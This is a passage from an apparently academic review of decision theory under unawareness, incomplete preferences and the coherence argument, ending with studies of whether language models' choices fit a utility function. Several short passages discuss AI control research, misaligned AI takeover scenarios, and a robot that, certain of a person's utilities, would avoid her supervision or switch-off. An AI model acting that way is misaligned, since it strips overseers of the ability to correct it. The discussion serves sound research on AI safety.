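The case for caution is strongest when an opponent controls what Alice discovers. Always revising is right if she can trust her new prior, but she has least reason to trust it when an opponent chose which possibilities went into it. Refusing to revise would guard against such an opponent, but it would also throw away discoveries she needs. She might do better to ask what else the opponent could have shown her, though she may not be able to answer.

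The Center on Long-Term Risk also lists conditions under which an agent that always revises might want to stop. Revising may take too much computation, or the agent may expect it to lead to beliefs or preferences it doesn't now endorse. Other agents may also respond differently to an agent that never revises. For example, a fixed policy may be easier to simulate, which makes it a more effective commitment. An agent that understands how others will respond can account for those responses from the start.

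### What informed parties choose to reveal

Economists have studied a milder version of Alice's problem, in which one party to a contract decides what to mention to the other. In *Rationalizable Screening and Disclosure under Unawareness*, a buyer wants to order goods from a contractor but doesn't know his cost per unit. She offers a menu of contracts, each with a quantity and a payment, designed so that contractors with different costs will choose different contracts. She has never thought of some of the possible costs. Before she writes the menu, the contractor can tell her that such costs exist, without saying whether they are his own.

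Suppose a contractor's cost per unit could be about 1, 2 or 3, but the buyer has thought only of 1 and 2. Say she orders 10 units from a contractor whose cost is 1 and 6 units from one whose cost is 2. She pays 12 for the 6 units, which just covers the cost. A contractor whose cost is 1 could take that contract and make a profit of 6, so to get him to supply 10 units she has to pay 16, which covers his cost of 10 and leaves him the same profit.

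If she learns that costs of 3 exist, she might add a contract for 3 units at a price of 9. That contract would also be profitable for the other two types, so she would have to pay each of them 3 more.

| Contractor's cost per unit | Units ordered | Profit if he says nothing | Profit if he mentions costs of 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 6 | 9 |
| 2 | 6 | 0 | 3 |
| 3 | none, or 3 if the buyer knows of such costs | 0 | 0 |

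(In the paper, each cost is a cent below the whole number, so a contractor with the highest cost makes a few cents by speaking up.) The orders for 10 and 6 units stay the same because the buyer follows the ratio rule for whichever of the old costs she can't rule out.

All three contractors tell the buyer about high costs. This helps her if she is dealing with a high-cost contractor, who would otherwise have turned down every contract. But if she is dealing with a contractor whose cost is 1, she now pays 19 for the 10 units she would have got for 16. Like the normal predictor, this contractor profits by making her think of a type that he isn't.

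With more than three possible costs, the buyer's suspicion can sometimes discourage a contractor from telling her about a cost she hasn't considered. In one example, she knows of four costs, from 0.99 to 3.99, and the contractor can tell her about a fifth, 4.99. If she concludes that only contractors with the two highest costs would mention it, she designs the menu for those two. A contractor with a cost of 0.99 then keeps quiet, because he earns 278.98 that way and 277.92 by speaking up. Contractors with costs she had never thought of still speak up.

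If the buyer is unaware only of low costs, nobody tells her about them. Mentioning them would make every contractor look expensive, and a low-cost contractor profits from a menu written for less efficient ones. So she hears only about possibilities that lead her to pay more. If she used her past surprises to estimate what she was still missing, as the conservationist could with her records of earlier releases, her sample would be badly skewed.

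A buyer who knows that a seller could show her a certificate of quality can normally take its absence as a bad sign. Sellers with fairly good certificates then have a reason to show them, and so do sellers with slightly worse ones, until almost everyone discloses. The paper cites work by Heifetz, Meier and Schipper showing that this process breaks down when the buyer has never thought of the quality in question, because she doesn't notice the seller's silence about it. It also cites a model in which an insurer mentions some risks in a contract and leaves out others that the customer hasn't thought of. *Kuhn's Theorem for Games of the Extensive Form with Unawareness* (2025) lists political campaigning as another application.

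A buyer with several contractors to choose from can do better. Pram and Schipper, in *Efficient Mechanisms under Unawareness* (2025), design procedures in which the parties report what they know to a mediator, who combines everything they are aware of and passes it back so they can add detail to their reports. This repeats until nobody has anything to add. In procurement, an auction of this kind pools what all the bidders are aware of and leads to an efficient outcome. But these procedures require a mediator and rules that everyone follows, and Alice has neither.

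### What happens to the premise about exploitation

The coherence argument assumes that nobody will be able to exploit a sufficiently advanced AI system. If "exploit" means inflicting a sure loss, Alice's game is not a counterexample. But that assumption then doesn't help predict what she will do, since neither daring nor swerving leads to a sure loss.

If "exploitable" also applies to an agent whose opponent profits by choosing what it discovers, the premise that very capable agents can't be exploited is probably false for some of them. When the probability p of a crazy predictor is 0.2, an Alice who always revises has an expected utility of −1. Making herself unexploitable would lower it to −2, because she would gain 1 against normal predictors but lose 9 against crazy ones. An observer who assumed that a capable Alice can't be exploited would expect her to dare, but she expects to do better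 by swerving.

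## Deciding whether an agent that expects surprises needs complete preferences

Alice could compare daring with swerving because she had assigned a probability of 0.2 to crazy predictors. Suppose instead that every probability from 0.05 to 0.5 seems equally reasonable to her. Swerving when dared is still worth −1, but always daring is now worth anything from −0.5 to −5, so the better policy depends on which probability she uses, and she has no reason to pick one over another. The AI safety researcher Anthony DiGiovanni thinks that people who try to do the most good for everyone are in this position with every choice. If the same is true of AI systems with far-reaching goals, they may have good reason to violate completeness.

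### Expected values that are not single numbers

DiGiovanni (2026), in *Cluelessness*, addresses impartial altruists, people who give weight to everyone an action affects, however distant in space or time. The argument has three premises:

- To justify preferring A to B on impartial grounds, you need reason to expect that an idealized version of yourself, able to add up all the consequences of both, would give A the higher expected value.
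- If you understand the consequences too coarsely, you have no reason to expect your idealized self to rank A above B, below B or level with it.
- Your understanding of consequences across the whole cosmos is that coarse, because many have never occurred to you and you can picture others only vaguely.

So impartial altruism gives you no reason to prefer any action to any other, although other values, such as honesty or compassion, still might.

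DiGiovanni (2025) models this in *Why impartial altruists should suspend judgment under unawareness*. The agent lists the hypotheses it is aware of and adds a catch-all for the rest. It then imagines more specific versions of each and gives every version a value. For example, "a misaligned AI takes over" might mean that the AI fills the reachable universe with paperclips, or that it leaves 1% of that universe to humans. The agent has no basis for choosing one set of weights for these versions, so it keeps every reasonable set, perhaps including both 0.8 and 0.2 and the reverse. It counts option A as better than option B only if A has the higher expected value under every set it keeps.

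For the conservationist, releasing the moth was worth 70 − 300q, where q is the probability that it becomes a pest. If she can't narrow q down further than 0.1 to 0.5, releasing it is worth anything from 40 to −80, while uprooting by hand is worth 0. By DiGiovanni's rule, neither is better. This is a preferential gap and not indifference, since a bonus of 5 for releasing the moth wouldn't settle the matter. (Under maxmin expected utility she would go by the −80 and keep uprooting. DiGiovanni's rule has no such bias towards caution.)

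She might narrow the range by looking at past releases of foreign species. DiGiovanni doubts that an impartial altruist can do anything similar. The hypotheses that occur to people are a biased sample, since people notice the ones that interest them or make their plans look good. Dividing the possibilities more finely doesn't help much, because the number of categories grows exponentially with the number of features and each category remains vague. DiGiovanni's main example is research on AI control, which aims to keep AI systems from causing harm even if they have bad goals. This research might lower the probability that AIs take over and spread through space by 2 percentage points, or raise it by 1 if it makes companies complacent. DiGiovanni acknowledges that these figures are made up, because nothing supports a narrower range.

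DiGiovanni gives two reasons not to assume that the unknown good and bad effects cancel out. The first is that not knowing whether the good or bad effects are larger is different from knowing that they are equal, and the second is that any new discovery would upset the balance. The first reason seems right. The second is weaker, since an estimate can be balanced now and still change when new evidence arrives.

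Ordinary decisions, such as choosing a sandwich, also involve unawareness, and DiGiovanni doesn't want to conclude that nobody can make them. The proposed dividing line is whether the comparison depends on arbitrary choices about how to fill in the details, but it isn't obvious which decisions fall on which side. Buhler (2026, *The Train to Arbitraryland*) suggests starting with an idealized case, a button and a certain catastrophe, and adding sources of uncertainty one at a time to see where a justified preference becomes an arbitrary one. If some real decisions come before that point, the third premise is false for them.

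The rule that A must be better under every reasonable set of weights is also open to challenge. Suppose the conservationist's range for q runs from 0.05 to 0.25. Releasing the moth is better for any q below about 0.23, but under this rule the few values above that make the options incomparable. Vinding (2026), in *Defusing cluelessness with degrees of justification*, points out that the edges of such a range are vague, and denies that being better throughout the range is the only standard of justification. DiGiovanni answers that any way of weighting the middle against the edges brings back the arbitrary precision that the range was meant to avoid. That worry is reasonable when the range is evenly split, but much less so when only a small part of it favors the other option.

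### From altruists to other agents

DiGiovanni says the conclusion covers "any very far-reaching value system". The premises about coarse understanding don't depend on altruism. A system that wanted to maximize the number of paperclips that ever exist would have to compare consequences over the same distances and times as an altruist. Counting paperclips is easier than measuring welfare, but the system would still have to predict which of its actions led to more of them. A system that only has to book flights for next week can ignore nearly all of those consequences. So completeness is hardest to justify for ambitious systems, which are the ones people usually have in mind when they use the coherence argument to predict danger.

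The premise about justification is harder to apply to AI systems, because it concerns what an altruist can defend on reflection, whereas training might give a system a settled ranking that it never tries to defend. DiGiovanni's argument therefore doesn't imply that capable systems will have gaps in their preferences. But it does undermine one reason to expect complete preferences, namely that any sufficiently good reasoner would end up with them.

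Defenders of completeness can still appeal to the money pump argument. DiGiovanni replies that this argument assumes decision-tree separability, the principle that what an agent may rationally choose depends only on the options still available, not on those it has turned down. Thornley's rule, which forbids options worse than one the agent has already given up, violates this principle. DiGiovanni finds the principle far less plausible than the requirement that an altruist's preferences be based on expected consequences.

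### Behaving like a maximizer without deciding like one

Clifton and DiGiovanni (2024), in *Winning isn't enough*, accept that an agent should avoid strategies that are certain to leave it worse off. They read the coherence arguments as showing that an agent is disposed to play such a strategy if its behaviour doesn't fit expected utility maximization for any prior and utility function. On this reading, the arguments don't require the agent to calculate with precise probabilities or determine which prior it should have. A prior fitted to the agent's choices afterwards may have nothing to do with what the agent believes.

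An agent could instead keep a range of probabilities and use a rule called Dynamic Strong Maximality to identify which plans are permissible given that range. The agent then picks one of these plans and sticks to it. It might compare their worst cases, or choose the plan that best respects its moral constraints. Clifton and DiGiovanni say such an agent is immune to sure losses. An observer could then describe it as a maximizer, although it never based its decisions on one precise set of probabilities.

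In the discussion of *Winning isn't enough*, one reader argues that the difference is smaller than it looks, because an agent might have to bet on any question and so must set odds for everything in advance. If those odds fit a single prior, and the agent may bet only at odds within its own range, then that prior must be one it considers reasonable. The reply is that the prior is only a mathematical summary of the agent's behaviour, so the agent need not find it believable.

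Suppose an agent recalculates at every step by listing the permissible plans afresh and following one of them. It can end up with a combination of steps that it would have rejected at the start, such as paying to order moths and paying again to cancel. To prevent this, it also has to exclude plans dominated from some fixed earlier standpoint. That works as long as the earlier standpoint covers everything in the plans, which it may not once the agent's awareness has grown. Before the conservationist thought of pests, she had no view of "order, then cancel if the moth might be a pest", so she has to rebuild the earlier standpoint using what she knows now, as the Center on Long-Term Risk asked Alice to do.

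Gaps between acts also don't imply gaps between plans. Suppose a donor has no idea whether a cause does good or harm, and puts the value of each dollar anywhere from −5 to 5. A report that is equally likely to be favourable or unfavourable will move that value up or down by 1. If x is the value per dollar before the report,

value of giving $1,000 whatever the report says = 1,000x

value of giving $2,000 only if it is favourable = 0.5 × 2,000 × (x + 1) = 1,000x + 1,000.

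The second plan is better by 1,000 whatever x is, even though the donor can't say, before or after reading the report, whether giving is better than not giving. A reader of *Winning isn't enough* uses a similar argument to suggest that an agent may be clueless about every act and still have reason to wait and learn. The argument requires a precise probability that the report will be favourable, and it assumes that looking up the report has no important side effects.

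The second stage of choosing, in which the agent picks among permissible options, can produce odd behaviour. Suppose an adviser can stay silent or call a project good, and she can't compare the two. She stays silent because that is less trouble. Then she notices a third option, which is to recommend the project only if the evidence turns out well. She prefers this to silence, so she rules silence out, but she can't compare it with calling the project good. The conditional recommendation is the most trouble of the three, so she calls the project good. Noticing an option that she doesn't take has reversed her choice between the other two. No fixed utility function over the three options fits both choices, and growing awareness regularly adds options like this.

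### Treating unawareness as unfinished thinking

In August 2026 the Effective Altruism Forum held a competition for replies to DiGiovanni, which received 76 entries (Aldred and Tremlett, 2026, *Results*). Thornley, who had defended incomplete preferences against the coherence argument, won first prize for an essay challenging DiGiovanni's. Clifton and DiGiovanni were two of the three judges. According to *Results*, the judges saw some promise in the winning essays but did not significantly change their minds.

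One reply would restore single numbers. West (2026), in *Unawareness as a computational constraint*, starts from cases where someone has all the relevant facts but hasn't put them together. You may know that people who give up beef partly switch to smaller animals, and that smaller animals spend more days on factory farms for each calorie they provide. You may still not have realized that a campaign against beef could therefore increase the total time animals spend on factory farms. An ideal Bayesian would already have drawn that conclusion, and on West's view you lacked only the time to think it through.

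Let v be your current estimate of how much better A is than B, and let R be the expected sum of the squares of all the changes that further reflection will make to it. If reflection is as likely to move the estimate up as down, weighted by size, then your final estimate has mean v and variance R. Cantelli's inequality, which limits how often any quantity falls far below its mean, gives

P(reflection reverses the ranking) ≤ 1/(1 + v²/R).

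With v = 3 and R = 1, the limit is 1/(1 + 9) = 0.1. No lower limit holds without further assumptions. For example, if the final estimate has a 10% chance of being 0 and a 90% chance of being 10/3, its mean is 3 and its variance is 1, and there is a 10% chance that it lands exactly at the point where the ranking starts to reverse. If the final estimate followed a bell curve with the same mean and variance, the chance of reaching that point would be only about 0.1%. With v = 1 and R = 1, the limit rises to 0.5.

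The formula assumes that your estimates have no predictable drift. This assumption is close to Awareness Reflection, and West defends it with the same kind of Dutch book. West also compares it to logical induction, a way of assigning probabilities to mathematical claims before anyone has proved them. The assumption seems reasonable for an agent that trusts its later self, but it requires the agent to have a single estimate and to be able to average over its future ones. The conservationist whose values run from 40 to −80 has no single estimate to use as v in the formula. West has described an agent to which DiGiovanni's second premise doesn't apply, but hasn't shown that everyone can become such an agent.

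To estimate R, West also assumes that large considerations tend to come first. Someone choosing between two AI safety projects will think early about how useful the results would be, and only much later about which project a friend finds cooler. Suppose the agent's estimate has moved by 4, then 2, then 1, then 0.5, and it expects each further change to be half the last. The squares of the remaining changes add up to about 0.08, so with v = 3 the chance of a reversal is below 1%. Now add a 10% chance that the agent has missed something that would move the estimate by 6 in either direction. R rises to about 3.7, and the upper limit on the chance of a reversal rises to 29%. The result therefore depends almost entirely on the agent's answer to the original question of how likely it is to have missed something large.

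West answers that the order only has to be right in the agent's own judgment. If Bob becomes an influential politician, his opinion may turn out to be the most important consideration, but the agent had no reason to expect that. This answer makes the assumption more plausible but weakens the conclusion, because the limit applies to what the agent would believe given the information it has, and that belief may still be badly wrong.

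Chess engines show that something like this can work. Stockfish, a leading engine, searches for longer when its choice of best move keeps changing. In West's example, the choice changed on the 16th round of search and changed back on the 18th, and the engine stopped after the 20th, having picked the same move three times in a row. In the comments, Pedro Afonso objects that engines have learned from huge numbers of similar positions, while the far future may resemble nothing anyone has seen. West agrees that estimating R requires assumptions about the kind of problem the agent faces.

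This account fits the conservationist, who knew what moths and pests were but had never connected them. It fits less well when an agent couldn't reach the missing idea by reflecting on what it already knows. West classes missing facts as ordinary uncertainty, but that is right only if the agent can conceive of what it doesn't know.

West's formula would be useful for forecasting where it applies. An observer who knew v and R, and trusted the agent's estimate of R, could conclude that thinking alone had at most a one-in-ten chance of changing the agent's mind.

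### Three principles that conflict

Afonso (2026) gives a different argument against using ranges in *A simple impossibility result about rational decisionmaking under unawareness*. An agent chooses between two buttons, A and B. In possibility 1, pressing A makes an event happen and pressing B prevents it. In possibility 2, someone has swapped the cables, so the effects are reversed. The agent regards both as possible but gives neither a probability. It may choose between the buttons at random, with any odds it likes.

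Afonso proposes three principles:

- Consequentialism: the agent's odds depend only on the set of possibilities and on what each act leads to in each of them.
- Symmetry: if two acts swap consequences, they also swap odds.
- Reflective stability: if the agent can choose between its usual way of deciding and some other way with different consequences, it chooses its own.

Swapping the consequences of A and B turns possibility 1 into possibility 2 and vice versa. The set of possibilities is unchanged, so by consequentialism the odds of pressing A and B stay the same. By symmetry, those odds must also swap. Both conditions hold only if the agent presses A with probability 50%.

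Next, the agent can either decide for itself or hand over to a delegate that presses A with probability 75%. Reflective stability implies that it decides for itself. In a second version, the delegate always presses B, and someone tosses a fair coin after the agent has chosen who decides. If the coin lands heads, whoever is in charge faces the two buttons as before. If it lands tails, the event happens in possibility 1 and not in possibility 2, whatever anyone presses.

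| | Chance of the event in possibility 1 | Chance of the event in possibility 2 |
|---|---|---|
| First version, agent decides | 50% | 50% |
| First version, delegate decides | 75% | 25% |
| Second version, agent decides | 75% | 25% |
| Second version, delegate decides | 50% | 50% |

Reflective stability requires the agent to choose itself both times, so it must take the 50%/50% option in the first version and the 75%/25% option in the second. But both versions offer the same two options, so consequentialism requires it to make the same choice in each, and therefore no agent can satisfy all three principles.

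The proof does not depend on whether the event is good or bad, and it does not involve growing awareness, since the list of outcomes is fixed. The problem arises because the agent has two possibilities and no probabilities for them. If the agent thought them equally likely, every row of the table would give the event a 50% chance. The options would then have the same consequences, and reflective stability would not apply.

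One way out is to insist that the agent assign probabilities, and Afonso suggests that being unaware in this way may make no sense. Afonso also considers whether every way of behaving in such a situation is wrong. Dropping symmetry seems the least attractive option, because the agent would have to favour a button for its label. Dropping consequentialism is more promising, because an agent that remembers which policy is its own can choose that policy both times, much as Thornley's agent remembers what it has turned down.

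Reflective stability is probably the best principle to weaken. An agent with incomplete preferences may regard both options as permissible, and it is stable enough if its own way of deciding is always permissible. Requiring it to always choose its own way would force it to have a preference it lacks. Weakening the principle removes the contradiction, but an observer can no longer predict which option the agent will take.

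### What gaps cost and what they may buy

An agent with incomplete preferences may trade itself into a loss unless it remembers its past choices or keeps to a plan. It may also forgo gains. If the conservationist picks arbitrarily, she might keep uprooting when releasing the moth was worth 40. But a precise guess would help her only if it were better than chance. For local goals, a track record often shows that such guesses are better than chance. DiGiovanni points out that nobody has such a record for effects on the whole future.

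Some people defend precise probabilities by arguing that agents who use them do better in practice. DiGiovanni objects that "better" means better on average over some set of problems, and that choosing the set already assumes precise probabilities. *The Learning Trap* (2026) tries to resolve this dispute by simulating a precise Bayesian agent and an imprecise one. Someone still has to choose which problems the simulated agents face, so DiGiovanni's objection applies here too. The objection is weaker for a company training an AI system, because the company knows roughly which tasks it wants done and can reward whatever does them best. Training may therefore remove gaps in the system's preferences on familiar tasks and leave them elsewhere.

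Another argument is that gaps in preferences make AI safer. Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon (2025), in *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities*, study a robot that tries to satisfy a person's preferences and learns them from the person's choices. The robot can carry out its proposed action, do nothing, or defer to the person, who can approve the action or switch the robot off.

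If the person sometimes makes mistakes and the robot is certain what the person wants, deferring is never the best option. Suppose the robot knows the proposal is worth 4 more than doing nothing, and the person would wrongly reject it 10% of the time. Acting is worth 4 and deferring is worth 3.6. If the robot instead thinks the proposal is equally likely to be worth 10 or −6, and the person still errs 10% of the time, acting is worth 2 and deferring is worth 0.5 × 0.9 × 10 − 0.5 × 0.1 × 6 = 4.2, so the robot defers.

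Incompleteness comes in when the person has competing values. Someone who cares about both cost and fairness may find two options incomparable. If the robot's designers force her to choose, she may pick one today and the other tomorrow. The robot will take this for error, and a robot that was certain of her utilities would then avoid her supervision even though she is perfectly rational. Benavoli and colleagues prove that if she can answer "incomparable", and the robot represents her values as several utilities instead of one, no other option dominates deferring to her. They criticize the usual way of training language models on human preferences for forcing such choices. (They also want shutdown instructions to take absolute priority over every other task, which violates continuity.)

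This incompleteness has a different source from DiGiovanni's, since the person in the model is fully aware and knows both options and both of her values. The result is also weaker than it may sound, because the robot may take an option that nothing dominates but is still free to take another. Benavoli and colleagues say that a robot facing incomparable options remains undecided and does nothing.

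The argument might extend to a robot that suspects it has overlooked some consequences. If it admits that it can't rank its proposal against doing nothing, it has no reason of its own to override a person who says no. A robot that forces a ranking by assigning an arbitrary number might have such a reason. How much deferring helps depends on who is aware of more. An entomologist who knows that moths can become pests should certainly have the last word over a robot that has never considered the possibility. If the robot alone has thought of pests, deferring helps only if it also tells the person about the risk.

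## Checking what learning systems do when new actions appear

Most of the agents discussed so far have been people or idealizations. Computer scientists have also worked out what a machine can learn when it starts out unaware of some of its options, and in a few cases they have built and tested such a machine. Other researchers have measured the preferences of language models, which is the closest anyone has come to testing the coherence argument on real AI systems.

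### An action for finding actions

*MDPs with Unawareness* (Halpern, Rong and Saxena, 2014) starts from the Markov decision process, a standard model of an agent that acts repeatedly. At each step, the agent is in one of several states, and its action earns a reward and moves it to another state with some probability. The goal is to maximize the long-run average reward. Earlier algorithms could learn to do almost as well as possible without being given the rewards or probabilities in advance, but they needed a list of the available actions.

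In the new model, the agent knows only some of its actions. It also has a special action, "explore", which leaves the state unchanged but may reveal an action it didn't know about. Someone playing a video game without instructions explores by trying out keys, and a mathematician explores by looking for new methods of proof. Let D(t) be the chance that attempt number t succeeds, given that one action remains to be found and all earlier attempts have failed. What the agent can learn depends on the sum

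D(1) + D(2) + D(3) + …

If the sum of the D(t) grows without limit, the agent can learn to act near-optimally. If the sum is finite and no single attempt is certain to succeed, no algorithm can guarantee near-optimal behavior, because the chance of finding nothing is the product of all the factors 1 − D(t), which stays above zero.

| Chance of success on attempt t | Chance of nothing after 10 attempts | Chance of nothing after 1,000 attempts | Can the agent learn to act near-optimally? |
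|---|---|---|---|
| 1/(t + 1)² | 0.55 | 0.5005 | No |
| 1/(t + 1) | 0.09 | 0.001 | Yes, quickly |
| Always 1/100 | 0.90 | 0.00004 | Yes, quickly |

The first row is an example from the paper. The agent is more likely than not to find nothing however long it explores, even if it knows that exactly one action is missing and what reward that action would give. Similarly, a mathematician may know how valuable a proof would be, but that doesn't help them find it.

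The last row describes an agent that tests control settings at random from a finite set, which is how Halpern and colleagues picture a machine that learns to fly a helicopter. "Quickly" means in polynomial time, so the time needed stays manageable as the problem grows or the required certainty rises. The agent learns quickly if the sum grows as fast as the logarithm of the number of attempts. If the sum grows only like the logarithm of that logarithm, the agent still learns, but halving its chance of failure can require squaring the number of attempts.

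Their algorithm is optimistic in that it assumes any action it hasn't tried often enough yields the highest possible reward, so it keeps trying such actions until it has enough data to correct that assumption. It treats exploring in the same way, up to a limit. With N states and a tolerated failure probability of δ, the agent stops exploring a state once the chances of discovery, summed over its attempts there, reach ln(4N/δ). For ten states, δ = 0.05 and a constant chance of 1/100 per attempt, that takes 669 attempts in each state.

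The agent has to be told the discovery chances, and if the figures it is given are too high, it will stop looking for new actions too early. Schipper's rule for estimating surprises from past ones would put the chances on the favourable side of the threshold, since under it the chance of something new falls roughly in proportion to 1/t. In one respect the agent's job is easier than the conservationist's, because it sees the reward from each new action it tries and so never has to decide for itself what a new kind of outcome is worth.

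### Learning from an expert

Some discoveries are very hard to make by trial and error. *Reasoning about Unforeseen Possibilities During Policy Learning* (Innes, Lascarides and colleagues, 2018) describes an agent that grows barley and thinks it knows the best seed and fertiliser. One year the crop comes up deformed. A neighbour explains that a fungus spreads in hot weather and that fungicide prevents it. The agent would probably never have thought of fungicide by planting more barley, and it now has to add a new variable, the fungus, and a new action, applying fungicide, to its model of farming.

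When this happens, the agent largely follows the ratio rule. It splits each of its theories about what determines the yield into a version with fungus and a version without. By default, it gives nine-tenths of the theory's old probability to the version without fungus.

They tested the agent on ten randomly generated problems, each with 21 yes-or-no variables and so about two million possible combinations. The agent began aware of one action and one outcome, and learned from 3,000 pieces of evidence, some of them messages from a simulated expert. The table shows how much average reward each agent's final policy would lose compared with the best policy. Rewards range from 0 to 50. The two columns show the problems on which the main agent did best and worst.

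| Agent | Best case | Worst case |
|---|---|---|
| Knew all 21 variables from the start | 0.08 | 0.03 |
| Used discoveries and kept its old beliefs | 0.34 | 0.97 |
| Used discoveries but reset its beliefs each time | 0.78 | 1.44 |
| Ignored discoveries | 1.85 | 3.05 |

So keeping old beliefs helped the agent find a better policy, but it made less difference to the reward the agent collected along the way. In the best case, the main agent collected less than 1% more reward over the whole run than the agent that ignored discoveries, partly because every message from the expert used up a turn. It collected no more than the agent that reset its beliefs. The agent that knew everything from the start often took three to eight times as long to run.

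*Learning Factored Markov Decision Processes with Unawareness* (Innes and Lascarides, 2019) extends the approach to tasks with many steps. The expert interrupts only when the agent is doing badly, to point out a better action, which the agent may never have heard of. If the expert recommends different actions in two situations that look identical to the agent, the agent infers that it is missing a variable and asks what was different. It also asks for help when it can't find any reward function that fits the rewards it has received. This is a neat way to detect unawareness, because the agent can tell that its list of variables is incomplete without having to guess what is missing.

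In one test, a robot had to buy coffee and bring it to its owner. It initially knew only how to move and whether the owner had coffee. In another, an agent in a factory had to shape, paint and join parts, with 14 actions and about 774,000 combinations of state and action. In both tasks, the agent learned to behave almost optimally, and did so faster than a version that started afresh after each discovery. When the expert advising the robot was more tolerant of mistakes, the robot typically never learned that it could fetch an umbrella, because staying dry mattered too little for the expert to mention the umbrella.

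When the agent discovers something, it keeps its existing estimates of each state's value and corrects them as rewards come in. If the conservationist did this, she would start by treating damage to native plants as if it made no difference. This default is sensible for a robot that can get wet a few times and learn from it, but much less sensible for releasing a moth.

Innes and Lascarides prove that the agent's average loss eventually falls to a level the expert tolerates, as long as every variable matters to the best policy. But they assume an expert who knows everything, never makes mistakes and wants to help. Their result therefore doesn't cover the contractor who mentioned high costs only when it raised his price, or the predictor who made Alice think of crazy drivers.

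The results still give the coherence argument some support. An agent can begin with a very incomplete list of actions and end up close to maximizing expected reward. An observer could predict this from the true rewards and the complete list, but not from what the agent knew or valued at the start.

### Prices that no fast trader can beat forever

An agent can also be surprised by a conclusion it could have reached by thinking longer. Suppose it assigns a probability of 0.5 to the billionth digit of π being even. A trader who has calculated the digit can bet against the agent and be certain to win. If that counts as exploitation, any agent without unlimited time to think is exploitable.

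*Logical Induction* (Garrabrant et al., 2016) proposes a standard that a limited reasoner can meet. Every day, the reasoner posts a price for each mathematical sentence, which is its probability that the sentence is true. Meanwhile, a process such as a theorem prover keeps adding to a list of proved sentences. The reasoner meets the standard if no efficiently computable trader can exploit its prices, that is, make unlimited profits over time while risking only a limited loss. "Efficiently computable" can be taken to mean that the trader's running time on day n grows no faster than some fixed power of n. The paper's main theorem is that, for any such list, some computable way of setting prices meets the standard.

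A trader may still win a dollar on the billionth digit of π, but it can't find a quick rule for picking such digits and keep winning forever. The guarantee therefore covers the long run, whereas a traditional Dutch book can consist of bets made in a single afternoon.

Logical induction covers new conclusions but not new actions. *A Formal Approach to the Problem of Logical Non-Omniscience* (2017), a shorter account of the theory, defines the list of proofs as a growing set of sentences in a given language. Because the language stays the same, someone could write down on the first day every sentence the reasoner will ever assign a probability to. If that language includes moths, pests and native plants, the reasoner may take a long time to connect them, as the conservationist did. If it has no word for pests, the definitions don't specify what should happen when somebody introduces one. The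 reasoner also has no preferences and only assigns probabilities. Logical induction is a good answer to the complaint that coherence takes too much computation, but it doesn't help when the list of possibilities grows.

### Whether language models' choices fit a utility function

The agents above maximize reward because their designers programmed them to. Nobody programs a utility function into a language model, so finding that its choices fit one would be more interesting.

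Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, wrote 500 short descriptions of outcomes, ranging from receiving a kayak to a 10% fall in global poverty. They showed pairs of these to 23 language models, the newest from late 2024, and made the models say which they preferred. They asked about each pair repeatedly and in both orders. They then fitted a model in which the utility of each outcome varies from one answer to the next, following a bell curve with its own mean μ and variance σ². The chance of choosing x over y is

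P(x over y) = Φ((μₓ − μᵧ)/√(σₓ² + σᵧ²)),

where Φ gives the share of a standard bell curve that lies below a given value. If the means are 1 and 0 and each variance is 0.5, the model should choose x about 84% of the time.

To measure the fit, they checked how well the fitted utilities predicted choices they had left out. The predictions improved as models got larger. Other signs of coherence also became stronger:

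- Among the largest models, fewer than 1% of sampled triples of outcomes formed a cycle.
- The value a model placed on a lottery came closer to the average value of its prizes.
- When models answered open questions, such as which painting to save from a fire, the largest ones named their highest-utility option more than 60% of the time.

This is striking evidence, since nobody set out to give the models a consistent ranking. It is weaker evidence of completeness. When a model has no clear preference, it often picks whichever option is labeled "A". Mazeika and colleagues average over both orders, which turns this into an even split, and they treat the split as indifference. But a model with a preferential gap would probably answer the same way. To tell the two apart, one would have to improve one option slightly, like adding a dollar to Thornley's Fabergé egg, and see whether the even split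 disappears.

In *Incoherent Values?*, Ajayi, Chowdhury and Lazar (2026) did improve the options, though for a different purpose. They took 100 of the same statements, wrote seven versions of each, from least to most attractive, and compared every version with 30 other statements. If a model prefers A to B, it should also prefer a better version of A to B, so a coherent model should never choose the versions less often as they improve. On average, only 59.5% of the sequences met this condition, and the 16 set-ups they tested ranged from 10% to 80%. Yet the models could usually tell which version was better, since they picked it about 97% of the time when comparing two versions of the same statement directly.

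Larger models were not reliably more coherent. Reasoning before answering raised the scores of all three sizes of GPT-5.4, in one case from 25% to 58%, but lowered GLM-4.5's score from 80% to 71%.

The score is strict, because a single small dip among the seven versions counts as a failure. Yet a model that didn't respond to the improvements at all, and rejected all seven versions every time, would get a perfect score. Claude Opus 4.6 with reasoning had the highest score, but its choices least often showed a clear trend as the versions improved. Ajayi and colleagues also found that a version's place in the sequence helped to predict held-out choices. The models seem to prefer better versions overall, but too unevenly for any single comparison to be reliable.

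### One ranking or several

Chawla, Thompson and Young (2026), in *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences*, question whether models have a single ranking. They had seven models compare cities by population, isotopes by half-life, jokes by how funny they are, and people by which of them a runaway car should hit. Suppose a model picks A over B 60% of the time and B over C 70% of the time. If it has one ranking, with the same random noise for every item, it should pick A over C at least 70% of the time. The models broke this rule far more than chance would explain, even when the wording and order of the questions stayed the same.

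This doesn't quite refute Mazeika and colleagues, who allow some outcomes to be noisier than others. Suppose A has a mean of 2 and a standard deviation of 3, while B and C have means of 1 and 0 and standard deviations of 0.1. Then A beats B about 63% of the time and B almost always beats C, but A beats C only about 75% of the time. So the rule can fail even when there is only one ranking.

Cycles are harder to explain away. For example, GPT-OSS 20B chose to sacrifice a male athlete rather than a male executive, the executive rather than an old woman, and the old woman rather than the athlete, and no assignment of means fits all three choices.

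Chawla and colleagues suggest that a model contains several consistent rankings and that a different one may govern each answer. Its choices taken together can then go in circles, as a company board's votes can. A mixture of rankings often predicted choices better than a single one. Predicting Gemma 4 31B's choices took only one ranking for the car dilemmas but about three for the jokes. Predicting DeepSeek-R1 14B's choices in the dilemmas took nearly five, though the method became unreliable at five in trials on made-up data.

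Ford, Bahk and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-Derived Preference Judgments Are Not Self-Consistent*, found large inconsistencies in a related task. They asked six models for numerical judgments of what a person would want when choosing flights, apartments and hotels, such as how much the person would pay for an item. No single utility function reproduced the answers. The models were estimating somebody else's preferences, so the results don't show that their own preferences are incoherent. The inconsistencies still matter to anyone who wants an AI agent to act on such estimates.

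### Choosing an outcome and working for it

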